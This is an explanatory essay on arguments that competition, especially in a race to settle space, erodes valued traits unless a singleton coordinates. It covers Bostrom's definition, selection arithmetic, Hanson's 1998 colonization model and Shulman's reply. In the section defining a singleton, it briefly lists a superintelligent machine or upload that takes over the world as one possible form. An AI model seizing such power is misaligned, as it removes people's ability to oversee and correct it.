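# Evolutionary competition arguments for a singleton: Hanson, Bostrom and Scott Alexander

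## What a singleton is and how selection can remove a trait

A singleton, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Evolutionary competition arguments for a singleton are about what happens, in the long-run future of intelligent life, to things that people value but that do not help anyone spread. Music, leisure and idle curiosity take time and resources that could go into raising more descendants, winning more customers or settling more land. The worry is that, if competition rewards whatever spreads fastest, people who give such things up will eventually make up nearly everyone, and that only an authority without rivals could prevent this.

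Most of the discussion goes back to three texts. Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) is an economic model of how settlers would behave at the front of a wave of space colonization. Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) is about evolutionary paths that could end in a dystopia and what could steer a population away from them. Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), first published on the blog Slate Star Codex, is about competitions in which each party gains by sacrificing something of value, until everyone has lost it and nobody is ahead. Bostrom and Alexander concluded that only coordination over the whole domain of competition, which in Bostrom's terms means a singleton, could stop the loss. Hanson did not draw this conclusion in his paper.

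### Selection among things that copy or grow

Selection is the process by which types that grow or copy themselves faster come to make up a larger share of the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* lists variation, inheritance and reproduction among the conditions for evolution by natural selection. None of these three is specific to genes or living bodies.

Other things being equal, a firm that puts all its profit into opening new branches will outgrow a rival that spends part of its profit on a staff orchestra. If new branches keep the habits of the firm that opened them, orchestras become rarer among branches, even though nobody has decided to get rid of them. Hanson expected his analysis of space settlement to apply to companies too, since they in a sense colonize the space of possible products and designs.

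Something similar can happen to whole societies. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives the rise of agriculture as the historical example. Farming drew more food from a given area than hunting and gathering did, so farming societies supported larger populations and tended to win fights over land. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers had poorer nutrition and more disease than foragers, and Assadi thinks most people would probably not have chosen the change if they had had a choice. Farming spread partly by imitation rather than reproduction, so selection among societies is a looser process than selection among genes. Either way, the share of people who farmed grew, and after some thousands of years nearly everyone did.

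Uploads, meaning human minds copied into computers, would fit the pattern more closely than firms or societies do, though no one has made one. An upload could be copied as fast as the hardware allows, and the copy would inherit everything from the original, whereas raising a human worker takes about two decades. Assadi expects that such minds would evolve rapidly in uncontrolled competition, first towards being better at their jobs.

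### The arithmetic of shares

How fast does a slower type lose ground? The answer needs only the difference between two growth rates. Suppose the slower type grows at a rate *a* and the faster type at a rate *b*, and call the difference *s* = *b* − *a*. After a time *t*, exponential growth has multiplied the slower type by e^(*at*) and the faster type by e^(*bt*). Divide one by the other and the ratio of slower to faster, which is to say the odds of the slower type, has changed by a factor of e^(−*st*):

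odds after time *t* = starting odds × e^(−*st*)

To turn odds back into a share, divide the odds by one plus the odds. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* contains the same derivation for two competing lines of cells, assuming both grow exponentially and do not interact.

Suppose the slower type starts with 99% of the total, or odds of 99 to 1, and grows one percentage point a year more slowly than its rival, so *s* is 0.01.

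| Years | Odds of the slower type | Share of the slower type |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 99% |
| 100 | 36.4 | 97.3% |
| 200 | 13.4 | 93.1% |
| 300 | 4.9 | 83.1% |
| 460 | 0.995 | about half |
| 700 | 0.09 | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.0045 | about 0.45% |

The type's share barely changes in the first century. Most of the fall comes between the second century and the seventh. A bigger head start helps little, because the time the type takes to fall to half grows only with the logarithm of its starting odds. A type that begins at 99.99% instead of 99% still drops to half after about 920 years.

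The speed at which selection shifts population shares depends on the difference between growth rates, not their ratio. Shares shift at the same pace when two types grow at 1% and 2% as when they grow at 10% and 11%. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, criticizes biologists for reporting the ratio, which can make selection look faster in a slow-growing population than in a fast-growing one when it is not.

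A type whose share of the total is falling can still grow in number. If the slower type grows at 2% a year and the faster at 3%, the slower type is nearly 500 million times as numerous after a thousand years as it was at the start, even though it makes up less than half a percent of the total. Someone who cares about how much music there is could be content with that outcome. But if the total cannot grow, the slower type eventually dies out. In a world limited to ten billion individuals, the same *s* would bring it below a single individual after roughly 2,760 years.

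But *s* may change as the world fills up. Chevin points out that it stays constant under crowding only if the type that grows faster at first can also sustain a larger population. If both types have the same ceiling, *s* shrinks towards zero as the population approaches that ceiling, and the slower type keeps roughly the share it had when the space filled up. The value of *s* can also depend on how common each type is. A trade that pays better the fewer people practise it will tend to survive at some low level, even if it would do very badly as the occupation of the majority.

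There is also a historical reason for doubt. A difference of one percentage point takes centuries to matter, and it has to stay in the same direction throughout. According to Assadi, technology has lately changed too fast for any one set of practices to spread across the world before the conditions that favoured it disappeared. If technological change slowed or stopped, selection would again have enough time to work.

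### A molecule that lost its virus

Selection can change the shares of existing types, and when copying sometimes goes wrong, it can also remove a trait from a lineage step by step. Biologists have observed this. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, took the RNA that carries the genes of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, and put it in a test tube with the enzyme that copies it and a supply of chemical building blocks. After 20 minutes they used a small sample of the product to start a fresh tube. They made 74 such transfers, shortening the interval in stages to 5 minutes to favour the molecules that finished copying first.

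Inside a bacterium, Qβ needs genes for its protein coat and for parts of the copying enzyme. In the test tube, the experimenters supplied the enzyme, and a coat was useless. Infectious RNA stopped appearing after the fourth transfer. By the 74th transfer, the molecules had lost 83% of their length. They could no longer direct the making of virus particles, and they produced new copies 15 times as fast as the full viral RNA.

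The genes for the coat disappeared because they took time to copy and brought no benefit, not because anything in the tube attacked them. The molecules kept the stretches the enzyme needs to recognize them, since a molecule without those left no copies. So the experiment is a good model for the fate of human values only to the extent that the things people value resemble the coat genes. Some probably do not. Trust within a team, for example, takes time to build but may well help the team compete with other teams.

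The experimenters also set the fitness function, the rule that determines how fast each type multiplies, by choosing the enzyme, the supplies and the intervals. Mills and colleagues noted that other selection pressures could produce molecules with other features exaggerated. In human societies, the fitness function comes partly from nature and partly from institutions such as property law and taxation. No one at present sets it for the world as a whole, but a singleton could.

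### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom took the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with one member. The powers of the agency at the top of his world order include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

A singleton could use its control over taxation to reverse the outcome in the table. A tax that cut the faster type's growth by more than one percentage point a year, and left the slower type's growth unchanged, would make *s* negative. An ordinary state could impose the same tax on its own citizens, but a rival outside its borders would keep growing untaxed and might one day overrun it, which is why the power to prevent threats also matters.

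Whether something is a singleton, in Bostrom's sense, depends on how far the domain extends. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were within reach. But several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to ever affect one another.

The definition does not specify what form the agency takes. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine powerful enough that nobody could threaten it or thwart its plans, or an upload that had become superintelligent and taken over the world. Bostrom also allows for singletons with no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values, those values together with their adherents would count as an "agency" in his broad sense.

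On Bostrom's account, a self-enforcing moral code could be a singleton, even without a capital city or head of state. Such a code might require its followers to give preferential treatment to other followers. While few people follow it, outsiders lose little by staying out. Once enough people have joined and can reliably tell who complies, joining benefits even someone who thinks the code is nonsense, so it may spread to everyone. It would then be a singleton if it were also detailed enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society.

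A singleton also does not have to make its inhabitants alike. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democratic state, in which many people pursue their own goals. A machine singleton might only keep the peace in the background, so people would hardly notice it in their daily lives.

According to Bostrom, all these forms share the ability to solve global coordination problems. A coordination problem arises when every party would be better off if all of them acted in a certain way, but each has reason to act otherwise unless it can rely on the others. Two states in an arms race would both save money by disarming together, but either would be vulnerable if it disarmed alone. Within a country, a government can often solve these problems by making rules and punishing those who break them.

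Most groups that coordinate internally still compete with others outside the group. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, observes that genes can coordinate within a body and creatures within a tribe, while genes, creatures and tribes compete on larger scales with little coordination. A singleton coordinates at the largest scale, so there is no larger scale on which it could compete.

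The definition of a singleton is broad enough to include an enforceable moral code or a lasting convergence of values, as well as a world government. This makes the claim that "only a singleton can stop this" easier to defend, but it also means the claim gives much less guidance about what anyone should build.

### Could, will and should

The claims that a singleton could arise, that one will arise and that people should want one are separate, and evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for the others.

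Bostrom describes several ways a singleton could arise. One agency might gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology and use it to keep others from catching up. Support for a singleton might also build slowly, perhaps sped up by a catastrophe, much as the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war.

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He thought it "more likely true than not". His main historical evidence is the growth of social organization from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. That evidence is suggestive at best, because bands and city-states had outside rivals that gave them a reason to combine, whereas the final merger into a singleton might have none. Bostrom thought better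 surveillance and reliable lie detection would make a singleton easier to form, while cryptography could make it harder, at least for singletons that rely on strong central control.

Whether a singleton would be desirable is a separate question from whether one will form. Bostrom wrote that singletons could be "good, bad, or neutral", and he discussed their benefits and dangers separately from his forecast. The two questions affect each other a little. If people believed that only a singleton could solve the problems they cared about most, more of them would work towards one, and if the drawbacks seemed to outweigh the benefits, resistance might prevent one.

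The evolutionary arguments are mainly about what people should want. They start with the arithmetic of selection, but they also require showing that the things people value are a handicap in competition, that the handicap lasts long enough to matter, and that no remedy short of a singleton would work. They also require some reason to expect that a singleton would treat those things better than competition did, because no rival would be left to displace a singleton that treated them worse.

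## Hanson's 1998 model of a race to settle space

Hanson wrote *Burning the Cosmic Commons* to improve the search for aliens, and in particular to explain why space looks as if nobody has ever used it. The paper also bears on the case for a singleton, because it describes a setting in which slower growth could remain a disadvantage for millions of years. It is the only one of the three texts built around a mathematical model.

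### Aliens and an unused sky

Anyone who searches for extraterrestrial intelligence has to guess what advanced civilizations would do. Hanson thought astronomers had studied planets, engines and radio signals carefully but relied on intuition about how societies behave. Some assumed that life fills every niche it can reach, and concluded from the lack of visitors on Earth that aliens must be very rare. Others assumed that civilizations outgrow the urge to expand. The astronomer Michael Papagiannis expected the galaxy to fill up with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations". Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that aggressive societies would destroy themselves with their own weapons, and they were willing to assume zero population growth among the survivors, which would make expansion very slow.

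Hanson wanted to replace these intuitions with economic theory, partly because a formal model shows which assumptions lead to which conclusions. He was most puzzled by how many resources seem untouched. A survey of 230 nearby sunlike stars had found that matter around each star intercepts less than one percent of its light. Huge clouds of gas and dust also show no sign of having been mined.

Hanson accepted that none of this is puzzling if expanding civilizations almost never arise. He asked whether the sky could look like this even if a wave of settlers had passed through our region long ago, and concluded that it could, provided the settlers were in a race.

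Hanson announced the paper on a mailing list in March 1998, and the usually cited version is dated 1 July. A year later, in another mailing-list message, *Burning Cosmic Commons*, he reported that the journal *Icarus* had asked him to revise and resubmit the paper (Hanson 1999). It has nonetheless remained an unpublished working paper.

### What the model assumes

Space in the model is nearly empty, with scattered "oases" such as stars where resources are concentrated. Settlers travel as "seeds". A seed lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which eventually launches its own seeds. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a less technical account from 2008, Hanson imagined seeds of any size from a grain of pollen to a battleship.

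The first seed to land at an oasis owns it. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so a settler cannot reserve one from a distance. Hanson assumed this because it is hard to see how anyone could police the seeds at the front, which may fly at a good fraction of the speed of light, when nothing can travel faster than light.

For selection to work, Hanson assumed that settlers' values vary or can mutate, that colonies are free enough to act on their values, and that other waves of settlement start far enough away to leave time for differences in values to have an effect. He did not assume that settlers want to race. Some might travel slowly and enjoy the view, but after enough generations neither they nor their descendants would be at the front, unless the descendants changed their habits.

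Sandberg (2018) notes in *Space races* that Hanson's settlers make short hops, which gives selection many generations to act over, whereas a civilization that launched probes directly at distant galaxies would go through only a few.

Hanson also assumed that technology has stopped changing and that everyone has the same technology. He thought this plausible once physical laws are well known and engineers have explored a very wide range of designs. The assumption removes Assadi's doubt about whether selection has time to work, but only by placing the race in the distant future.

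Hanson makes the remaining assumptions mostly to keep the mathematics manageable. Oases are identical and evenly spread, seeds fly much farther than the distance between neighbouring oases, and a seed that finds its target occupied is too weak to try another. Colonists are risk-neutral, meaning they care about the average number of successful descendants but not the variation around it. Hanson also assumes that colonists all have the same preferences once selection has acted on them.

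### From one seed to a moving front

Take a colony that has been growing for some years. Call its resources *R*, after subtracting the fixed cost of building a launch site. If each seed costs *C*, the colony can launch *R*/*C* seeds. Many will die on the way, from internal failures or from collisions with dust and cosmic rays. Let *A* be the number of seeds that a colony must launch for one, on average, to survive the trip. Then the number of seeds that arrive is

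*G* = *R* / (*CA*)

*G* is the factor by which the lineage grows in one generation, so the lineage multiplies if *G* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Behind the front, *G* must also be multiplied by the chance that a seed finds its target still empty. At the very front, almost every oasis is empty, so that chance is close to 1.

Let *x* be the distance a seed flies and *T* the time from one landing to the next, including the years of growth at the oasis and in flight. The lineage advances at an average speed of *x*/*T*. Settlers can raise this speed by launching sooner, but then they have fewer resources and so fewer seeds. They can also raise it by flying farther between stops, but then more seeds die. The settlers at the leading edge are those who achieve the highest *x*/*T* while keeping *G* at 1 or more.

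At that front, *G* is exactly 1. If *G* were higher, a lineage could keep pace with the front and also multiply there. Some of its members could then trade a little of that growth for speed, by launching slightly early or flying slightly farther, and still replace themselves. They would pull ahead and become the new front. The front is therefore stable only when settlers have no surplus growth left to trade for speed. On average, just one of the seeds launched from an oasis survives to colonize another, so heavy losses between oases offset the rapid growth at them.

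This makes toughness very valuable. Suppose a colony launches a trillion seeds, one survives, and the risk of death per light-year is constant. A seed then has a one-in-a-million chance of surviving each half of the trip, because the chances for the two halves are equal and multiply to one in a trillion. A seed that is twice as penetrating faces half the risk per light-year, so its chance of surviving the whole trip is also one in a million. The colony would need only a million of these seeds to expect one survivor, so each would be worth up to a million times as much to settlers as an ordinary seed. If penetration doubled again, a thousand seeds would be enough.

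A trillion is only an example, since Hanson said in 2008 that it was unclear whether a typical oasis would send out ten seeds or ten trillion. In either case about one seed succeeds, much as a plant in a stable population scatters thousands of seeds and leaves one successor on average.

### How much speed a good life costs

The paper contains a relation that shows what the speed of the front, *w*, depends on. If *v* is the speed of the seeds, then

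1/*w* = 1/*v* + (mortality rate per unit distance) / (growth rate)

Each term is in years per light-year. The first is the time a seed takes to fly one light-year. The second is the time a colony takes to grow enough extra seeds to replace those that die over that light-year.

Hanson did not put numbers into this relation, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose seeds fly at half the speed of light, the death rate is one per light-year (so about 37% of seeds survive each light-year of travel), and colonies grow at a continuous rate of 10% a year. Then 1/*w* is 2 + 10, or 12 years per light-year, and the front moves at about 0.083 times the speed of light.

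Following a single generation gives the same result. A colony that starts with the resources of one seed needs about 276 years at 10% growth to be able to build a trillion seeds. It launches them all, and one is left after 55 years of flight, 27.6 light-years away. The lineage has advanced 27.6 light-years in about 332 years, an average of 0.083 times the speed of light.

Suppose some settlers spend half their growth on living well, whether through music, large families who stay at home, or anything else that does not build seeds. Their colonies grow at 5% a year, so they need about 553 years to make the trillion seeds, and their front moves at only 0.045 of light speed.

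| Illustrative case | Seed speed (fraction of light speed) | Death rate per light-year | Growth per year | Front speed (fraction of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything spent on expansion | 0.5 | 1 | 10% | 0.083 |
| Seeds at almost light speed | 1 | 1 | 10% | 0.091 |
| Seeds twice as penetrating, at no extra cost | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% | 0.143 |
| Half of growth spent on living well | 0.5 | 1 | 5% | 0.045 |

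Faster seeds hardly speed up the front in this example, because settlers spend five of every six years growing and only one flying. What they do at home matters far more, so spending on anything other than expansion greatly slows the front.

If both groups set out together and nothing blocks the slower one, its settlers will always have travelled about 54% as far as the faster settlers (0.045/0.083). Volume grows with the cube of distance, so they will have reached about 16% of the volume the faster settlers have, and the faster settlers will already have passed through all of it. Unlike a slower type growing in a single place, the slower settlers also arrive second, so their prospects depend on what the first arrivals left. Critics have since disputed how much speed settlers with other values would have to give up.

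The example leaves out that real colonies run out of good resources, so their growth slows. The growth rate in the relation is the rate at the moment of launching. Hanson showed that, with a constant death rate, settlers at the front launch only after growth has begun to slow. While growth is still speeding up, another year of waiting yields more than the last year did, so anyone who was right to wait until now should keep waiting. He drew the odd conclusion that people on Earth who want their descendants to keep up with the front should not leave the solar system in earnest until economic growth here has begun to slow, reversing the historical trend.

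### What the front leaves behind

Small accidents of timing and speed make even the best racers fall back. Hanson was especially interested in those who fall back, since most of the settled volume will eventually lie far behind the front. He assumed that they keep their ancestors' preferences, and so want above all to have descendants near the front.

In a steadily moving wave, such settlers value a seed at the front a million years from now as highly as a seed at the front today, so they will wait as long as necessary for an investment that keeps pace with the wave. But the front moves on during each year they spend at an oasis, so they will stay only if growth makes up for the lost ground.

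As competition for oases increases, colonists stay longer before launching seeds, try poorer kinds of oasis and spend more on finding out which ones are still empty. But if seeds can never do better than the example's half light speed and one death per light-year, the relation implies that no colonists in the wave would wait at an oasis growing more slowly than 10% a year. They would turn down a project returning 3% a year, however large its eventual yield.

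Hanson explained the unused starlight by proposing that collecting most of a star's output, or extracting much of its mass, may take too long to yield a return. Settlers take the resources that support rapid growth and mostly leave the slower ones. He compared the front of settlement to a wildfire that turns the kindling to ash and burns past the tree trunks. The front would also miss an occasional oasis, and our solar system could be one.

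The paper's title is therefore a little misleading, since most of the matter and energy in the cosmic commons does not burn. In his 1999 message, Hanson explained that settlers use up whatever lets a seed grow quickly into a site that can launch more seeds. If seeds grew faster in comets than in asteroids, we might find systems with plenty of asteroids and few comets. The other resources are mostly left over because they don't help settlers get ahead of the frontier.

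Few settlers would remain in the emptied region, and any stragglers would be in a hurry to leave and have little reason to send radio messages to Earth. When a reader asked where the alien artefacts were, Hanson answered in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) that settlers might not stay long enough to build visible ones.

The model makes predictions that astronomers could check. There should be a wall of fresh settlement somewhere, possibly very far away. Resources that could support fast growth should be missing nearby, even where we would expect them from ordinary physics. There might also be debris, such as abandoned mines and launchers, or the remains of seeds that died in flight. In 1998 Hanson wrote that astronomers had not observed these phenomena, but had also not looked for them and failed to find them.

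Hanson later explained the empty sky differently. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilizations, which expand quickly, visibly change the regions they control and prevent life like ours from appearing there. On this account, no such civilization has reached us yet, and we see none approaching because they expand so fast that one close enough to see would probably be here already. In the 1998 model, by contrast, a wave of colonization has already passed through and left the sky looking almost untouched.

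The puzzle remains. According to *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), waves of settlement could easily have filled the cosmos by now, even at a tenth of light speed. But even if Hanson's model fails to explain what we see in the sky, it could still describe our descendants. That depends on whether its assumptions will hold for people who leave Earth, not on whether a wave has ever come this way.

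### Second waves and people who stay put

Hanson thought the most serious gap in his analysis was that it barely considered slower waves. Settlers with different preferences might follow the racers and live on the resources that grow too slowly to interest a racer. They might come from the same home world, or descend from racers whose values have changed.

Hanson gave a rough test of when it would be safe to ignore a second wave of settlers. If the second wave starts from the same place as the first and moves at substantially less than 79% of its speed, it will reach substantially less than half of the first wave's volume, because 0.79 cubed is about a half. This assumes that the first wave has not run into a wave from elsewhere. In the illustrative example, settlers who spend a quarter of their growth on living well would move at about 78% of the top speed, so a second wave of them would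 reach nearly half of the first wave's volume, which is too much to ignore.

In discussion, a correspondent suggested that mutation would produce "squatters" who followed the pioneers. Hanson readily conceded that this was plausible and said he had not modelled it. In 1999 he allowed that there might be third and fourth waves, and that life that stays around would eventually fill everything in, though perhaps more slowly than a naive analysis suggests.

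By 2008 Hanson had further argued that a lineage can remain competitive at the front even if it occasionally diverts a tiny fraction of its resources, at oases far behind, to settlers who drop out of the race. A few such settlers would be enough to change the regions behind the front "from dead and empty to lively and full". They could develop their own oasis and then send seeds to the deserted ones around it. Because an invasion across interstellar distances would use more resources than it gained, whoever settled down first could hold the area indefinitely.

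This greatly changes the picture of a burnt-out commons, because the race need not decide how most people far behind the front will live in the very long run. The people who fill the empty region would still descend from racers rather than from the slower settlers, and their way of life would depend on whatever habits of staying put the racers happened to carry. Hanson called these habits "somewhat arbitrary", since selection at the front works against them only weakly and does not otherwise shape them. The outcome might or might not be rich in things that people value now, and the model is little help in predicting which.

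On Hanson's account, racers at the front would devote few resources to luxuries, and their lives would be about as hard as those of most wild animals today or of most humans in history, who lived near subsistence. He thought that they could still find value, nobility and happiness. The model covers only what settlers do with resources, so it does not establish what their experience is like, or whether they have any experience at all.

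Hanson also had not looked closely at unevenness in the medium between oases, such as the clumping of dust around galaxies, or at risks that strike a whole region at once, such as a gamma-ray burst. The model assumes a constant death rate, which simplifies the arithmetic. Behind the front, however, combining this assumption with risk neutrality implies that a seed would always do better to fly on than to land in a crowded region, so no seed would ever land. Hanson called this result nonsensical and concluded that the two assumptions are incompatible there.

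He also left the start of the process for later work, since technology would still be changing then and the first settlers might care a good deal about risk. In 2008 he estimated at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. He considered this very good for a forecast that far ahead, but it falls well short of a prediction that the race will happen.

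### Property rights that nobody modelled

The subjects Hanson left to future research included property rights and other forms of coordination among colonies. These matter most for the question of a singleton because they are the obvious ways to stop a race without one.

Hanson discussed them with Wei Dai, another member of the mailing list, within days of announcing the paper. Dai suggested that settlers could police one another: if someone took an oasis out of turn, the neighbours could treat all of that person's descendants as outlaws and attack them wherever they met. Hanson replied that property rights could only slow the wave down, because it already moves at the greatest possible speed without them. Anyone who broke the rules would get ahead of those who kept them, and the resources needed to catch a rule-breaker would grow roughly exponentially with the size of the lead. People who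 stayed ahead of the law-abiding settlers might not care about being outlaws.

Dai then suggested that settlers with a common ancestry might hold large stretches of the front, so that violations of rights would happen only at the borders between stretches. Hanson agreed that this might make rights easier to enforce inside each region. But the settlers in each region would still fear falling behind their neighbours, so the pressure for speed would return between regions.

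These replies are good reasons to expect enforcement to be difficult, but they are not a result of the model. Hanson told Dai that he had not modelled enforceable property rights and that doing so would be much more complicated. Leaving them out seemed realistic to him, and he also liked that it let him predict what settlers do from selection alone. If rights were enforceable, behaviour would depend on what the settlers value, and he was not sure how to predict that.

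Dai also pointed to the opposite extreme, in which property rights are perfect. People could then divide up the oases before anyone left home, and each settler could proceed at their own pace. This too would end the race, and the owners could apparently remain many independent powers.

### From the model to Bostrom's summary

In the 1998 paper, Hanson does not propose a world government or controls on settlement. He comes close to giving advice only about when to leave the solar system if one wants to keep up.

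Bostrom brought the model into the argument for a singleton, at first fairly cautiously. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) wrote that a colonization race could burn up the cosmic commons, because selection would favour replicators that used all their resources to launch more probes. He added that such a race might be impossible to stop once it began, so people might have to prevent it from starting.

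Bostrom makes a stronger claim in *What is a Singleton?*, where he lists avoiding such a race among the advantages of a singleton and says that Hanson's model predicts the race "in the absence of a singleton". Hanson's condition was narrower. When he first announced his paper, Hanson tied the selection effect to the lack of enforceable property rights in virgin oases. The paper adds the conditions about varied values, independent colonies and sufficient time.

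A world without a singleton might not meet those conditions. A dozen independent powers could agree on who owns which stars, and each could restrain the settlers it sends out. Bostrom's summary follows from Hanson's model only if we add the assumption that no such arrangement could hold at the front. Hanson's replies to Dai give this assumption some support, and it may well be right, but it concerns enforcement, which the model leaves out.

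Bostrom could answer that his definition of a singleton, which allows for a universal moral code, also covers property rights that every settler respects. That is doubtful, because a rule about who owns which star might not by itself produce the goal-directed behaviour he required of such a code. If the definition does cover such property rights, the summary means only that the race happens unless something effective prevents it.

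Hanson's 2008 restatement comes closer to Bostrom's reading. He wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate. As an extreme case, he imagined a strong central government that kept all colonists to nearly the same personality for a million years. If that personality preferred slow colonization, colonization would be slow.

While the region around Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, later, richer expeditions could overrun any settlers who broke away. Hanson argued that this becomes harder as growth at the centre slows, and that once enough varied settlers are moving away fast enough, threats and rewards from home cannot reach them. By then, even a government that controlled Earth could not stop the race.

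Hanson presented the central government as one end of a range and did not say that people should want it. He wrote that he was not trying to make the frontier world more likely by praising it or less likely by criticizing it. He said that whether it repelled or attracted him would have to depend on the other realistic options.

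## Whether settlers who value more than speed must lose the race

In the example above, settlers who spend half their growth on living well reach every star second because they start spending at the first stop. In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman argued that settlers who want good lives just as much, but are willing to wait for them, could expand almost as fast as settlers who want only to expand.

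### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Shulman imagined two advanced civilizations that start expanding from neighbouring stars at about the same time, with nobody else in reach. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people living rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, and their way of life produces much less welfare, or even misery on balance. If the Locusts were bound to take nearly everything, little could be done about it. An even split could be half as good as a universe the Eudaimonians had to themselves.

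Shulman expected something close to an even split, because the Eudaimonians can copy the Locusts' strategy. They race at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies they can, and only then turn resources into good lives. Their probes need to carry only one extra thing, an instruction to do this, which could be as short as an order to obey later messages from home. A probe that can cross space and build copies of itself already needs a huge store of data, so Shulman guessed that the instruction would add about a billionth to it. Because the data store is a small part of a machine with engines, shielding and tools, he suggested that the Eudaimonians might lose only a trillionth of their speed. At that rate, they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind by the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years.

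These are guesses about machines nobody has designed, and the outcome depends heavily on them. Suppose the two home stars are ten light-years apart and whoever reaches a star first keeps it. Each civilization is up to ten light-years closer to the targets on its own side of the sky. A lag of a hundredth of a light-year hardly matters, since the Eudaimonians still arrive first in about 49.95% of directions. With a penalty of one part in two billion, they would lag by five light-years at the farthest targets and win only a quarter of them. With a penalty of one part in a billion, they would win none.

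But Shulman expected luck, such as collisions, supernovae and uneven gaps between stars, to matter far more than a penalty of one part in a trillion. A head start of ten years would also make up for a penalty of one part in a billion.

A small enough speed disadvantage never has time to grow into a large one, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies recede too fast for anyone to reach them. Without that limit, in an infinite space full of unclaimed stars, even the smallest disadvantage would eventually let the faster civilization surround the slower one and take almost everything beyond it.

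The Eudaimonians would have to waste some resources too. Locusts who had fallen behind might dismantle whole solar systems for a tiny chance of getting one more seed to the front. Shulman thought the Eudaimonians would do the same early on, whenever it increased the total resources they could later turn into good lives. As empty targets ran out, extra speed would gain them less, and they could stop well before burning the last ones.

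The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), treats "locust-like" values as the hardest version of the problem, because good values may be inherently disadvantaged against them. In Shulman's argument, the only disadvantage, at least during expansion, is having to carry an instruction, but only if the Eudaimonians keep passing up good lives for perhaps billions of years and then actually stop. Shulman answered that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a human who has it.

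The Eudaimonians choose before launch how they will live once they stop, whereas the racers who drop out in Hanson's 2008 account have more or less arbitrary habits. The Eudaimonians' plan works only if their choice lasts through the journey.

### How many generations selection gets

Hanson assumed that no technology would let a seed cross a million light-years reliably and rapidly in one voyage. The short hops in his model, which give selection its many generations, depend on this assumption.

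Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, described a very different kind of expansion, in which a civilization builds a swarm of solar collectors around its star and uses the energy to launch probes directly at every galaxy within reach. Each probe carries a self-copying machine of about 30 grams. On arrival it slows down, lands, builds its own collectors and sends probes to that galaxy's stars. For probes with fusion rockets, flying at 80% of light speed, they counted about 760 million reachable galaxies. Launching two probes at each would take about six hours of the Sun's output. If the machine weighed 500 tonnes, collecting the energy would take about 11,400 years, which is still very little on a cosmic scale.

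This plan needs about two rounds of copying to reach every star. Armstrong and Sandberg concluded that the settlers' values would have far less opportunity to drift towards those of Hanson's racers, and that the project would be easier to control from the centre.

A rough calculation shows how much the number of generations matters. At 27.6 light-years a hop, as in the illustrative example of Hanson's model, settlers need about 3,600 hops to cross a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide. If a faster variant improves its odds against its rivals by 1% in each generation, its odds are 2% better after two generations and more than 10^15 times better after 3,600. If each copying has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing a probe's goals, 99.8% of lineages still have the original goals after two copyings, but fewer than 3% do after 3,600.

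Shulman thought probes could copy themselves accurately enough to survive thousands of hops, because a computer can compare several copies of its data and correct the differences. If each bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, and errors in different copies are independent, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about three times in 10^18. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) is more pessimistic. It explains the absence of alien probes by errors that build up in any self-copying machine whose parts have finite accuracy. It also argues that builders who judge a project by their own lifespans have no reason to spend resources on unlimited copying. On that account, however, the errors would end the expansion of Locusts and Eudaimonians alike after a limited number of copies.

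Minds can also change their goals without any copying error, by thinking or quarrelling. This could happen during a voyage unless the minds on board are dormant. If a probe carries a society, many generations could live and die between two stars, so the number of launches is a poor guide to how long selection has to act.

Making the journey in few hops also doesn't remove differences that exist at the start. Hanson allowed for settlers who want to win the race at any cost. If there were enough of them among the first colonists, he thought, a model of the best racing strategy might describe the front well. If there were only one or two, the model would do so only after enough generations of competition. In Shulman's case, the Locusts exist before anyone leaves home, so the Eudaimonians need to match their speed however few hops the journey takes.

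### What speed costs

Matching the Locusts might be ruinous if they were willing to burn everything. A moving object's energy rises without limit as it nears the speed of light, and a probe that brakes with a rocket must carry the fuel to do so. The table gives the mass a civilization must launch to land a 30-gram machine. The masses for the first three speeds are from Armstrong and Sandberg, and those in the last row follow from the same rocket equation.

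| Speed (fraction of light speed) | Energy of motion (multiple of rest-mass energy) | Delay behind light over a million light-years | Launch mass with antimatter braking | Launch mass with fusion braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 1,000,000 years | 0.08 kg | 20 kg |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 250,000 years | 0.2 kg | 13,600 kg |
| 0.99 | 6.1 | 10,100 years | 3.2 kg | 1.3 × 10^12 kg |
| 0.999 | 21.4 | 1,000 years | 24 kg | 1.1 × 10^18 kg |

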